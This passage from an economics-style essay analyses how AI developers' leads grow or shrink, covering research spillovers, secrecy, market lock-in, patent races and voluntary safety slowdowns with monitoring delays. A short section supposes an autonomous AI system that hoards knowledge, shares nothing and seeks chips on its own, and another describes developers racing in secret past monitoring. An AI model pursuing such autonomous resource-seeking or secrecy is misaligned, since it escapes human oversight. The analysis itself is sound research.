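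The correction shows that secrecy gains the leader little time if most progress is public anyway, though it doesn't refute the claim that leaks will stay slow. But the leader's own work may not stay at 10% of the progress it uses. If the leader automates its research and makes discoveries ten times as fast while public research continues at its old pace, that share rises to 53%. Less than half of the leader's progress then comes from public research that followers can also use. So public research best helps followers keep up before the leader automates, or if outside researchers get similar AI at about the same time.

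### Hiring the leader's AI

A follower could get AI similar to the leader's by paying the leader for access. Suppose the leader's first AI researcher helps build a second, which helps build a third, and the leader then sells access to the third. The follower can use it to build a fourth without having paid for the first two. On this view, self-improvement gives the leader less of an advantage than it would otherwise, because every improvement is also available to competitors.

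The growth equation supports this argument as long as the leader really does sell its best AI. With equal compute, the follower can now run as large an AI workforce as the leader, but it still has easier discoveries ahead of it:

growth rate of follower's A = δ × C^λ × (leader's A)^λ × (follower's A)^(−β)

Dividing this by the leader's growth rate gives the ratio gap raised to the power β. With a ratio gap of 2 and β at 1.01, the follower's software improves about twice as fast as the leader's. If the follower used its own AI instead, its software would improve 24% more slowly than the leader's. The gap closes at any value of r, and it closes faster when the leader improves faster, so this spillover keeps pace with automated research.

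The leader can respond by keeping its best models for itself. It could instead sell older models, models that are good only at narrow tasks, or finished products that AI has made. If the leader holds back each model for as long as the follower's lag, the follower gains nothing from buying it, because the follower's own AI is already as good. If the leader holds back each model for only two months, the follower's lag falls from six months towards two.

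A developer that sells its best model can still make it less useful to rivals. It can limit how much each customer uses, which would make it hard for a rival to run thousands of copies as AI researchers, since that takes a lot of compute. It can also forbid competitors to use the model for AI research, but violations would be hard to detect, because a request to speed up some code looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or a rival AI company.

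### What withholding costs

Developers already take steps against copying. OpenAI does not show users the full chain of thought of its reasoning models (the working they write out before answering) because competitors could train on it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment served a similar purpose. Both steps also make it harder for honest outsiders to check what the models are doing. Keeping a model off the market also costs the leader revenue, as the next section explains.

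A secretive leader may also make slower progress. Other developers can trade discoveries among themselves, and a leader that shares nothing may get none of them. Or competitors may have fewer new ideas for the leader to use, because they can no longer build on the leader's.

Burtsev models this with a matrix showing how much each developer's improvements lead to further improvements, at that developer and at the others. In the symmetric case with two developers, each 1% improvement leads to a further a% improvement at the developer that made it and b% at the other. Each round of improvement multiplies the sum of the two developers' gains by a + b and the difference between them by a − b. Joint progress is therefore self-reinforcing if a + b exceeds 1, but a lead is self-reinforcing only if a − b also exceeds 1.

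With a at 0.8 and b at 0.5, neither developer could take off alone, but together they do, and the lead disappears. A 1% improvement at the leader brings a further 0.8% at the leader and 0.5% at the follower, so the total gain rises from 1% to 1.3% while the difference falls from 1% to 0.3%. After another pass, the new gains are 0.89% and 0.80%, which total 1.69% and differ by only 0.09%.

With a at 1.2 and b at 0.1, the total is again multiplied by 1.3 on each pass, but the difference is multiplied by 1.1, so the lead grows. Someone who measured only how fast the whole industry was accelerating couldn't tell these two cases apart.

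By the same arithmetic, secrecy slows joint progress when a is 0.8. If the leader still benefits from the follower's work at 0.5 but the follower benefits from the leader's at only 0.1, the multiplier for joint progress falls from 1.3 to 1.02. The leader's percentage gains settle at about 2.2 times the follower's, so its lead grows, but progress barely amplifies. If the leader shares nothing, the multiplier drops to 0.8 and the takeoff ends for both. A leader with a at 1.2 has much less to lose from secrecy because it can take off alone, so secrecy is most attractive to a leader whose own research loop is already strong.

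In this model, each new discovery helps the other developer by the same amount, whatever the gap between them. That makes sense for developers who exchange new ideas, but a follower that mostly copies old ones gains less as it catches up. Real followers do both, so b and μ describe different parts of what they learn.

Burtsev also simulates larger networks, including one of three developers that share a great deal and one of three secretive laboratories that share little. Each sharing developer's own feedback is below 1, while the leading secretive laboratory's is exactly 1. The sharing network still goes from human-level AI to far more capable AI in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the secretive laboratories, despite putting in 20% less research effort and having a longer delay before improvements feed back into research. The secretive laboratories' capabilities gradually diverge.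 Burtsev chose the simulations' input values to illustrate the mechanisms, so the results are not evidence that real developers would gain as much from sharing.

### When the leader stops

The more a follower depends on the leader, the less it gains when the leader pauses. Gan (2026) derives this result for two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Each month, the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of its gap to the leader, much as in the rule above. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

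Gan uses a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the follower is six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. To fit both numbers, spillovers have to close 10.6% of the gap each month and provide 81% of the follower's initial progress. At that rate, they would halve the gap in about six and a half months, close to the middle case in the table, although Gan's capability scale differs from A. Gan inferred these spillover figures from the scenario and did not measure them.

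The follower needs twelve months instead of six because it runs out of things to copy. When the leader stops, spillovers are still large, but they fade as the follower gets closer, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slow research. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / μ

where μ is now the share of Gan's capability gap that spillovers close each month, and u is the progress the follower gets from spillovers divided by the progress it makes itself. A follower six months behind that learns nothing from the leader needs six months. If it gets 80% of its progress from spillovers, u is about 4 and it needs twelve.

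In the earlier example without spillovers, each month the leader paused shortened its lead by a month. According to Gan, a leader has more room to pause if its rival mostly imitates it. The leader can also slow down a great deal and stay ahead, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, this takes less than 1% of the leader's compute instead of the usual 50%. This works only because Gan's follower is weak. At the same capability level and on the same date, its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. A follower that had the leader's compute and relied entirely on its own research would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months.

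A pure imitator would never catch a leader that keeps advancing. If the leader advances at a steady speed, the imitator ends up 1/μ months behind, where μ is the rate at which knowledge spreads from the leader. At Gan's rate, the lag is a little over nine months. Doubling the leader's speed doubles the gap in capability but doesn't change the lag.

Gan then considers an agreement in which both countries stop developing more capable AI. Their capability gap stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so the two countries need more monitoring as the pause goes on, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is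 worth to them. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on values Gan assumed for how much each country cares about safety and control, but the shrinking response time follows from the growth of compute.

A leader that wants more time can slow the spread of its methods or the follower's own research. Halving the rate of spillovers raises the catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Gan uses the first change to represent better security and the second to represent chip restrictions, but does not include the cost of either.

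### A leader that sells nothing

An AI system acting on its own could close most of the channels. If it has no customers, nobody can distil its outputs or hire it for research. It needn't publish anything, and it has no employees who could leave. Competitors could still try to steal its weights or methods, and its developer might still have earlier versions, training code and experiment records. A follower that started from an earlier version would be behind by however long the system had been improving since that version.

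The system could still read everyone else's research, so knowledge would flow only towards it. With μ near zero, the gap would again depend on r and on the limits set by compute, development time and ceilings on software. But secrecy would not strengthen the system's own research loop. In Burtsev's terms, if its own feedback were below 1, it could take off only if others learned from it and it could use their improvements. It would still need chips, and without customers it would have to find another way to get them.

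## Adding money: when AI markets favour one winner

A leader that sells its AI lets followers learn from it, but its customers pay for the compute used to train its next model and supply some of the data. How much this widens the lead depends on how strongly sales respond to quality. In a winner-take-all market, a small advantage in quality or timing brings most of the sales. If AI is such a market, even a lead too small to matter in research could determine which companies have the money to continue it.

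### Why size pays

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) compare AI models with digital platforms such as social networks. Many platform companies competed at a loss for years, until one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. Economies of scale, network effects, user data, and habit drove this outcome, but they apply to AI to very different degrees.

Economies of scale are the clearest case, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year. A developer with 100 million customers spends $20 per customer in the first year, and one with 25 million spends $50. If both charge $30 a year, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one loses money. A single model can also write code, plan holidays and edit text, so a developer can spread its training cost over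 many products.

Rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support. If customers' payments leave $90 billion a year for training, nine developers can spend $10 billion each, but only three can spend $30 billion each. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models has roughly tripled every year. If revenue also triples, the market can still support nine developers, but they don't know whether revenue or training costs will grow faster. So far, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks has grown, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, because entry is expensive.

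Customers' data gives the leader a weaker advantage. Korinek and Vipra think user data improves models but isn't the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can favour the firm that is behind if each addition helps less than the last. Suppose every tenfold increase in data makes a model 10% better. A follower that grows from 1 million customers to 10 million then gains as much as a leader that grows from 10 million to 100 million, with only a tenth as many new customers.

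Being early may matter more than being big. Since 2023, many websites have blocked AI developers from collecting their text. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79% of US news sites had done so. Developers that collected the text earlier still have it. Newcomers can partly make up for the missing text with synthetic data, which an AI generates for training, but that takes compute.

Network effects, which make a product more useful to each user as others join, have been weak so far. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway if its neighbours use it too. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains almost nothing from the chatbot's other users. Network effects could grow stronger if a chatbot becomes a platform for other companies' products. OpenAI began letting outsiders build customised versions of ChatGPT in November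 2023, and within a year they had built more than 100,000.

The effect of habit is harder to judge. A company that has built software around one model must rewrite and retest that software to switch to another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) looks at requests for models whose weights anyone can download, and finds that old versions are still used alongside their successors. The work of switching could explain this, but customers may also be satisfied with the old version. The data are from one point in time, so they can't show which explanation is right.

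### How chance can pick the winner

The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that when several firms' costs fall as they grow, one firm eventually prevails, but he couldn't work out which. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) used a simple model to show how the winner can depend on chance.

Two technologies, P and Q, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer P and half Q. Each buyer chooses once and never switches. Every purchase makes that technology better for later buyers, for example because its makers learn from experience.

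Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, P and Q. Each buyer values the one they prefer at 10 and the other at 7.5, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first, everyone buys what they prefer. But once P is three purchases ahead, it is worth half a point more than Q even to a buyer who prefers Q. From then on everyone buys P, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens for Q if it gets three ahead. The table shows the same eight buyers, four of each kind, arriving in two different orders.

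| Buyer | First order: prefers | Buys | P's lead | Second order: prefers | Buys | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | 1 | Q | Q | −1 |
| 2 | Q | Q | 0 | Q | Q | −2 |
| 3 | P | P | 1 | P | P | −1 |
| 4 | P | P | 2 | Q | Q | −2 |
| 5 | P | P | 3 | Q | Q | −3 |
| 6 | Q | P | 4 | P | Q | −4 |
| 7 | Q | P | 5 | P | Q | −5 |
| 8 | Q | P | 6 | P | Q | −6 |

P wins seven of the eight sales in the first order and only one in the second, though the buyers and the technologies are the same. On average, the market settles after nine purchases. If P starts two purchases ahead, it wins five times out of six.

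Being better gives a product only a modest advantage. If P improves so that buyers who prefer Q value P at 8.5 instead of 7.5, P needs a lead of only two to take the market, while Q still needs three. P then wins 60% of the time. Once the market has settled, small subsidies don't reopen it. In the first order, a discount of just over half a point would have won buyer 6 for Q, but buyer 9 would need a discount of more than 3.5.

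*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that cars may have followed this pattern. Petrol engines gained their decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. But the result depends on returns that keep increasing. If the benefit of further adoption levels off, both technologies can survive, and if each purchase makes a technology less attractive, they split the market evenly.

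Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that the model leaves out foresight and ownership. They use an example of Arthur's in which the first buyer gets 10 from one technology and 4 from a second, which becomes the better one once enough people use it. Buyers who know this and expect many others to follow have reason to choose the second technology from the start. If they don't, its owner can pay early buyers to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. With 100 buyers expected, Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the owner of the better technology could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments, and the owner of the worse one only 1,450.

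Their main historical case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in the summer of 1977 with tapes that recorded for four hours instead of two, and within months it was outselling Betamax. Betamax's early lead in sales didn't protect it from a product that did more of what customers wanted.

This criticism weakens the claim that markets get stuck with the wrong technology much more than the claim that one technology takes the whole market, as VHS eventually did. For AI, it suggests that the winner would be whoever has the best prospects and enough money to act on them, rather than whoever got lucky with the first few customers. AI developers own their models and can charge low prices to win users. According to Korinek and Vipra, many observers in 2024 thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of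 running the models.

AI customers can also choose again next month, which Arthur's buyers can't. A leader therefore has to keep winning the customers it already has, unless its sales have made its product better or switching is expensive.

### Joining the market to the research loop

To see what sales do to a lead, suppose that the developer with better software also has more compute, because it sells more. Let η (eta) measure how strongly compute follows software quality:

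leader's compute / follower's compute = (ratio gap)^η

With η = 0.5, a leader whose software is four times as good has twice the compute. With η = 0, compute is equal, as in most of the earlier examples.

The growth equation for automated research gives each developer a growth rate proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β). Dividing the leader's growth rate by the follower's and putting in the assumption about compute gives

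leader's growth rate / follower's growth rate = (ratio gap)^(λ(1+η)−β)

The lead widens if this exponent is positive, which means that

r > 1/(1+η)

With η = 0.5, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.67. The table shows the two earlier cases (β = 1.01, with λ = 0.70 or 1.40) for a leader whose software is twice as good as the follower's.

| η | Leader's compute (follower's = 1) | r above which the lead widens | Leader's growth rate relative to follower's, r = 0.69 | The same, r = 1.39 |
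|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 3.46 |

When r is between the threshold and 1, the lead can widen while progress slows. If the leader's compute is fixed, its growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find, but the follower's growth rate falls further because it loses chips as well as time. A market can therefore make a lead self-reinforcing without a software intelligence explosion.

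Spillovers now have to be faster to close the gap. The earlier condition for a small lead to grow becomes (λ(1+η) − β) × leader's growth rate > μ. With r at 1.39 and η = 0.5, spillovers initially keep the gap from growing only if, on their own, they would halve it in less than five months, compared with 13 months in the earlier case.

The value of η partly depends on a loop inside the market. Customers pay for capability, which depends on training compute as well as software. Suppose revenue relative to the follower's rises by θ% (theta) when either software quality or training compute rises by 1%, and both developers spend the same share of revenue on compute. Better software then brings revenue, which buys compute, which brings more revenue, and the total effect is η = θ/(1−θ). The threshold simplifies to

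r + θ > 1

So a θ of one third is enough for η = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition for acceleration as a whole. The strengths of the research loop, the market loop and a route through research compute must sum to more than one, so neither loop has to be strong enough alone. But a lead depends on a developer's revenue relative to its rival's. If a better model only brings new customers into the market and a follower's similar model soon does the same, both developers accelerate and the lead need not grow.

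The calendar lag is no longer constant either, because the follower's compute at each stage now differs from what the leader had there. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total amount of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If each developer's compute grows at that rate, a follower six months behind has 1.8 times the compute it had when the leader was at the same stage. With η = 0.5, the lag lengthens only if the ratio gap is above 3.3. At smaller gaps, the follower gets through each stage faster than the leader did, even though it has fewer chips than the leader has now.

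### Where the derivation fails

The weakest assumption is that compute depends on sales. Suppose a leader with software twice as good earns $20 billion, the follower earns $10 billion, and each spends half on compute. Their compute budgets are $10 billion and $5 billion, so η is 1. If an investor gives the follower another $5 billion for compute, the two have equal compute and η is 0. Equal investments in both companies also reduce the leader's advantage. With an extra $10 billion each, the budgets are $20 billion and $15 billion, η drops to 0.42, and at r = 0.69 the lead shrinks.

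A state or a parent company with other income can do the same for a follower, and may spend more the further the follower falls behind, which would make η negative. At r = 1.39, a follower with software half as good needs only 21% more compute than the leader to improve equally fast. But investors can make matters worse for the follower by backing whoever is ahead.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what is left for research. Serving customers uses compute, so a leader with twice the sales needs more chips just to serve its customers. If competition drives prices down to the cost of running the models, sales pay for no research. If large experiments are a strict bottleneck, so that better software no longer adds to research effort, the threshold rises to r > 1/η. With η = 0.5, r would have to exceed 2.

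The formula helps with a choice from the last section, whether the leader should keep its best model to itself. If it sells only a model as good as the follower's, it gives up its sales advantage and η falls to zero. With r at 1.39, its lead widens anyway, though secrecy slows it down. With r at 0.69 and η at 0.5 before withholding, a lead that was slowly widening begins to shrink, so the leader depends on its customers, including any that are rivals.

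### How customers choose

Nobody has measured η directly, but several studies show how customers respond to better models. The most detailed, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of models through one connection.

Usage data from OpenRouter show little sign of lasting dominance. The most-used model typically stays on top for only a few months. The ten leading models of late 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during that year. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, because OpenRouter sells a service that makes switching easy.

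Azure's customers look less mobile. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50%, but most of those firms gave over 90% of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues read this as a sign that the firms were trying out the other models. Such a firm could move all its business at once if a trial went well, so the figures are compatible with both loyalty and sudden shifts.

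According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's users. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet, for example, drew most of their use from older versions. In the short run, then, a better model seems to do little to reduce a follower's revenue, though it could still raise the leader's through higher prices or new uses.

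Much of the market also doesn't need the best model. Programmers use models close to the frontier, but people use much weaker ones for translation and role-play. When use is ranked by the intelligence of the model, even the model at the 90th percentile is well below the best available. η is probably higher for a developer that sells to programmers than for one that sells translation.

Users still pay a premium for quality. Models whose weights anyone can download cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet their share of use stays below 30%. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that a model that is 10% cheaper gets only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That comparison is between different models, and expensive ones tend to be better, so it doesn't show what would happen if one developer cut its price. Demirer and colleagues compare the same model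 at different suppliers and find that a 1% lower price brings slightly more than 1% more use.

A leader can charge a premium only for the few months until others offer the same capability, so it has to turn that revenue into a better model quickly. The price of 2023's state-of-the-art capability has since fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price customers pay has hardly changed, because they move on to better models.

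Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms also went through years of competition like this, because each company hoped to be the one left at the end. Turnover among AI developers therefore shows that the market hasn't tipped, but is weaker evidence that it won't tip later.

### Has the best model earned the most money?

At the end of 2023, the leader in capability also led in revenue. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the best model, and the products it powered received 69% of spending on generative AI (39% for ChatGPT and 30% for Microsoft's products). Google received 7%.

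A year later the capability lead was nearly gone. Korinek and Vipra count 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's 55% of the time and the fourth-ranked developer's 58% of the time. OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its being first. In October 2024 investors valued the company at $157 billion.

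The early lead didn't last, at least among businesses. By late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Its figures also leave out consumers, so they aren't comparable with those for 2023. Menlo plausibly attributes Anthropic's position to coding, where the company had 54% of the market and customers pay for quality. Being best at one valuable task may matter more for revenue than overall rank.

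Money has also gone to developers that weren't ahead. Microsoft put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, but Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, which trains its models on Amazon's chips. Google and Meta pay for their models out of much larger businesses. Meta earns its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away. Seventeen months after Elon Musk founded xAI, it had a model in the top three. In these cases, a follower's compute didn't depend on sales of its models.

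Compute, on the other hand, has had a strong effect on capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, and methods particular to one developer. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance in the first year and 88% in the last. Over the same period, the best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress made compute only 7.5 times as effective. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

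That result mostly describes how the frontier moved over time. Two rivals that spend similar amounts can still differ because of their methods. Mertens and colleagues find that, among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. They calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, which leaves out much of the reinforcement learning behind newer models.

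The link from compute to capability therefore looks stronger than the link from capability to compute, which outside money has kept weak. Investors have to put in more each year to keep it weak. If spending on compute keeps tripling every year, a follower that needs $5 billion from investors this year will need $135 billion in three years. Investors will pay that only if they expect the follower to catch up or the market to have room for more than one developer.

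## Adding strategy: how leaders and followers respond

Whether a follower is worth funding depends partly on how hard the leader tries. In the analysis so far, each developer puts its available compute into research. If developers instead choose how much effort to put in, modest differences in effort can decide who gains, as modest differences in compute can.

A leader may press on because it is closer to the prize and has more to lose, or slow down because it already earns most of the available profit. A follower may give up, or it may gamble on an unproven method that usually fails but occasionally puts it ahead. Economists have worked out when each response makes sense, mostly by studying patent races.

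### A race for one prize

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms competing for a patent that goes to the first to make a discovery. The longer a firm has worked on the problem, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any moment. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but both firms would expect a loss if neither quit. Under these conditions, the firm that starts second quits immediately, even if it starts only a day later and has almost the same chance of winning. It cannot outlast the leader, because both firms know the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile whatever its rival does.

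This result holds only if the leader can be sure of staying ahead. In a second version, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage jumps ahead, so competing for a while may be worthwhile for the follower. In a third version, each firm learns what its rival has done only after a delay, which gives the follower a chance to catch up before the leader notices.

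In a small example of how the delay works, two developers compete for a prize worth 100. In each round, a developer can quit, work slowly (one step forward, at a cost of 10) or work fast (two steps, at a cost of 30). The leader needs one more step to finish, and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same round, the one that has taken more steps in total wins, and if they are tied, each has a 50% chance of winning. They choose at the same time, and the table shows each one's expected payoff.

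| | Follower quits | Follower works fast |
|---|---|---|
| Leader works slowly | Leader 90, follower 0 | Leader 40, follower 20 |
| Leader works fast | Leader 70, follower 0 | Leader 70, follower −30 |

If the leader were sure that the follower would quit, it would work slowly to save money. But then the follower would do better to work fast and force a tie, which would give the leader a reason to work fast too. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The leader works slowly 60% of the time, which makes the follower indifferent between quitting and trying, and the follower quits 60% of the time. The follower wins the prize in 12% of races and makes zero profit on average.

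The leader's average profit is 70. If the developers had been level with one step to go, both would have worked fast and each could have expected 20. A lead of two steps is worth 90, because the follower then quits for certain and the leader no longer has to work fast. Fudenberg and colleagues find the same pattern in longer races, where rivals that are close together usually compete hard and a follower two or more steps behind drops out. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's work, the smaller the lead that makes a follower quit.

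This example does not depend on λ or β. A lead can become permanent even if r is below 1, because the follower stops trying. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find a less extreme result. In their main model, luck affects progress and the firms keep adjusting their effort to the gap between them. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

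### Rewards along the way

A follower has more reason to keep competing if it can earn something without winning. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) find that the gap between two competing firms tends to grow or shrink depending on which gives the firms more combined profit, after subtracting what they spend on the competition.

Suppose two developers earn 4 each when they are level, but a leader earns 10 and a follower earns 1. If the follower catches up, it gains 3 and the leader loses 6, so the leader has more reason to work hard and the gap tends to grow. If the leader earned only 6, it would lose 2 by being caught, less than the 3 the follower would gain, and the gap would tend to shrink. The outcomes differ because a gap raises total profits from 8 to 11 in the first case but lowers them from 8 to 7 in the second.

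By this logic, the gap between AI developers should tend to grow if level rivals sell near-identical models and undercut each other until neither makes a profit, and to shrink if each is best at something different and both can charge high prices. But spending on research also matters, and Budd and colleagues find cases in which the follower works harder even though every other influence favours the leader. Each firm decides how much to spend based on how it expects the gap to change, and that spending in turn changes the gap.

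*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models competition that never ends. Each success lowers a firm's production costs, and a follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. When each innovation is very large, a leader one step ahead already earns nearly the maximum profit, so it stops doing research. Level firms do the most research, because a success lets them escape a rival that is holding down their profits. If level firms earn nothing, and firms don't discount future profits much and can't imitate each other, the model implies that a follower innovates only about 40% as fast as it would if it were level.

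When each innovation is small, a leader keeps working about as hard as a firm that is level with its rival. A follower works harder in proportion to the number of steps it is behind, as long as the two products differ enough for level firms to make a profit. In the patent race, distant followers quit instead. The results differ because Aghion and colleagues let a follower close the whole gap with one success, so a follower that is further behind has more to gain. If the products are identical, drawing level earns nothing and followers hardly try.

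### Which race are AI developers in?

AI developers, including those behind the leader, release better models every few months and earn money from each. A follower can also take several steps at once by distilling a stronger model or adopting published methods. In both respects, developers resemble the firms in Aghion and colleagues' model more than competitors for a single patent. That would change if developers came to believe that the first to automate research could disable all the others, as the leader does in Bostrom's scenario. Followers some way behind would then have reason to quit or gamble.

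None of these models includes increasing returns in research. Better technology does not make a leader's next step easier in any of them, although experience does raise the chance of discovery in the patent race. If r is above 1, a leader has more reason to press on than these models suggest, while an r below 1 makes coasting more attractive.

Progress in AI is also only partly visible. Competitors can test a released model, but the leader may have been using a better one internally for months. In the patent race, hidden progress keeps followers in the competition because they can hope to catch up unseen. Hidden progress does more harm when the technology is dangerous and developers would like to stop together.

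### A leader that slows down for safety

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but thought a slowdown would be very hard to enforce. In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

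In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking developers would voluntarily slow down. In their model, two developers each choose how fast to advance, from zero to a fixed maximum speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, so only the leader can reduce it by slowing down.

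In the cooperative outcome, the follower goes at top speed until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then it waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once all three are level, the developers advance together at the pace of safety research. The leader chooses to give up its whole lead because it would rather have a smaller share of a market that survives than a larger share of one that may not survive.

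Whether this happens depends on how dangerous it is for AI capabilities to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the danger is high, the leader slows down even if it expects the follower to race forever, because even a short safe period is worth more to it than any lead it loses. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or cooperation can last, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

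In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in this middle range, the leader is level with safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader slows down and the rival then cooperates, the leader's expected profits are about 7% higher than if it had kept racing. If the rival instead races on after catching up, the leader's expected profits are 1.5% lower. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will cooperate. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier to sustain. If the risk is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety research, raising the speed of safety research from half to three quarters of the top speed halves the danger needed to sustain cooperation.

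For AI, the model probably understates how much a leader loses by slowing down. Both developers have the same top speed, so a leader that lets its rival catch up loses profits but no advantage in research speed. With r above 1, it would lose both. The model also assumes that the follower's research is harmless, although a careless follower might cause a disaster with a less capable system.

Cooperation in this model helps followers catch up, because only the leader slows down at first. Some critics fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the companies already at the top. That concern would apply more to an agreement that made everyone slow down by the same amount from the start, since it could preserve the existing gap.

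### When rivals can't see each other stop

The example above assumes that the leader sees immediately whether the follower is cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where developers can observe a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, some months after building it. A developer could then race in secret and keep the lead it gained, because its rival can't exceed the top speed to catch up.

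Cooperation can survive a longer deployment delay when the danger is greater. Suppose a year of research at top speed multiplies a developer's own profits by about 2.7 and divides its rival's by about 2.6. Suppose also that both developers discount future profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half the top speed. If outrunning safety research brings a 5% risk of disaster per year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that cooperation lasts only if the delay is below about seven and a half months. With a 10% risk, the limit is 19 months. With less than 2.5%, cooperation fails even without a delay. A developer that raced in secret for seven and a half months would gain a lasting lead equal to nearly four months of progress at top speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR has done at Anthropic, could shorten the delay.

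*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a harder case, in which a developer that stops can never start again. If each developer immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would raise the risk of losing everything by more than it would raise profits. If one stops there, the other has no reason to continue, so neither loses its position by stopping.

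Slow detection can undo this. A developer that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In one example, progress is so dangerous that disaster would come after a year on average. Yet racing until the disaster is a stable outcome if developers take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Detection in AI should be much faster than that, but faster detection also tempts each developer to wait for its rival to stop first.

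The temptation matters most when trust is low. Suppose each developer sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the same values as before, if detection takes more than about 28 months on average, two willing developers may still stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops and the race always ends in disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will soon follow. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that a modest improvement in monitoring can be worse than no improvement.

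Together, these two models suggest that better monitoring could strengthen a developer's lead in a safe race and weaken it in a dangerous one. In the patent race, a leader that can watch its rivals closely can make them quit. When the danger is shared, such a leader can slow down and let its rivals catch up.

### Followers that join forces

Followers can also shrink a lead by pooling their compute and sharing their software. If n followers each have as much compute as the leader and work as one, the growth equation implies that the leader improves faster in percentage terms only if

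ratio gap > n^(r/(r−1))

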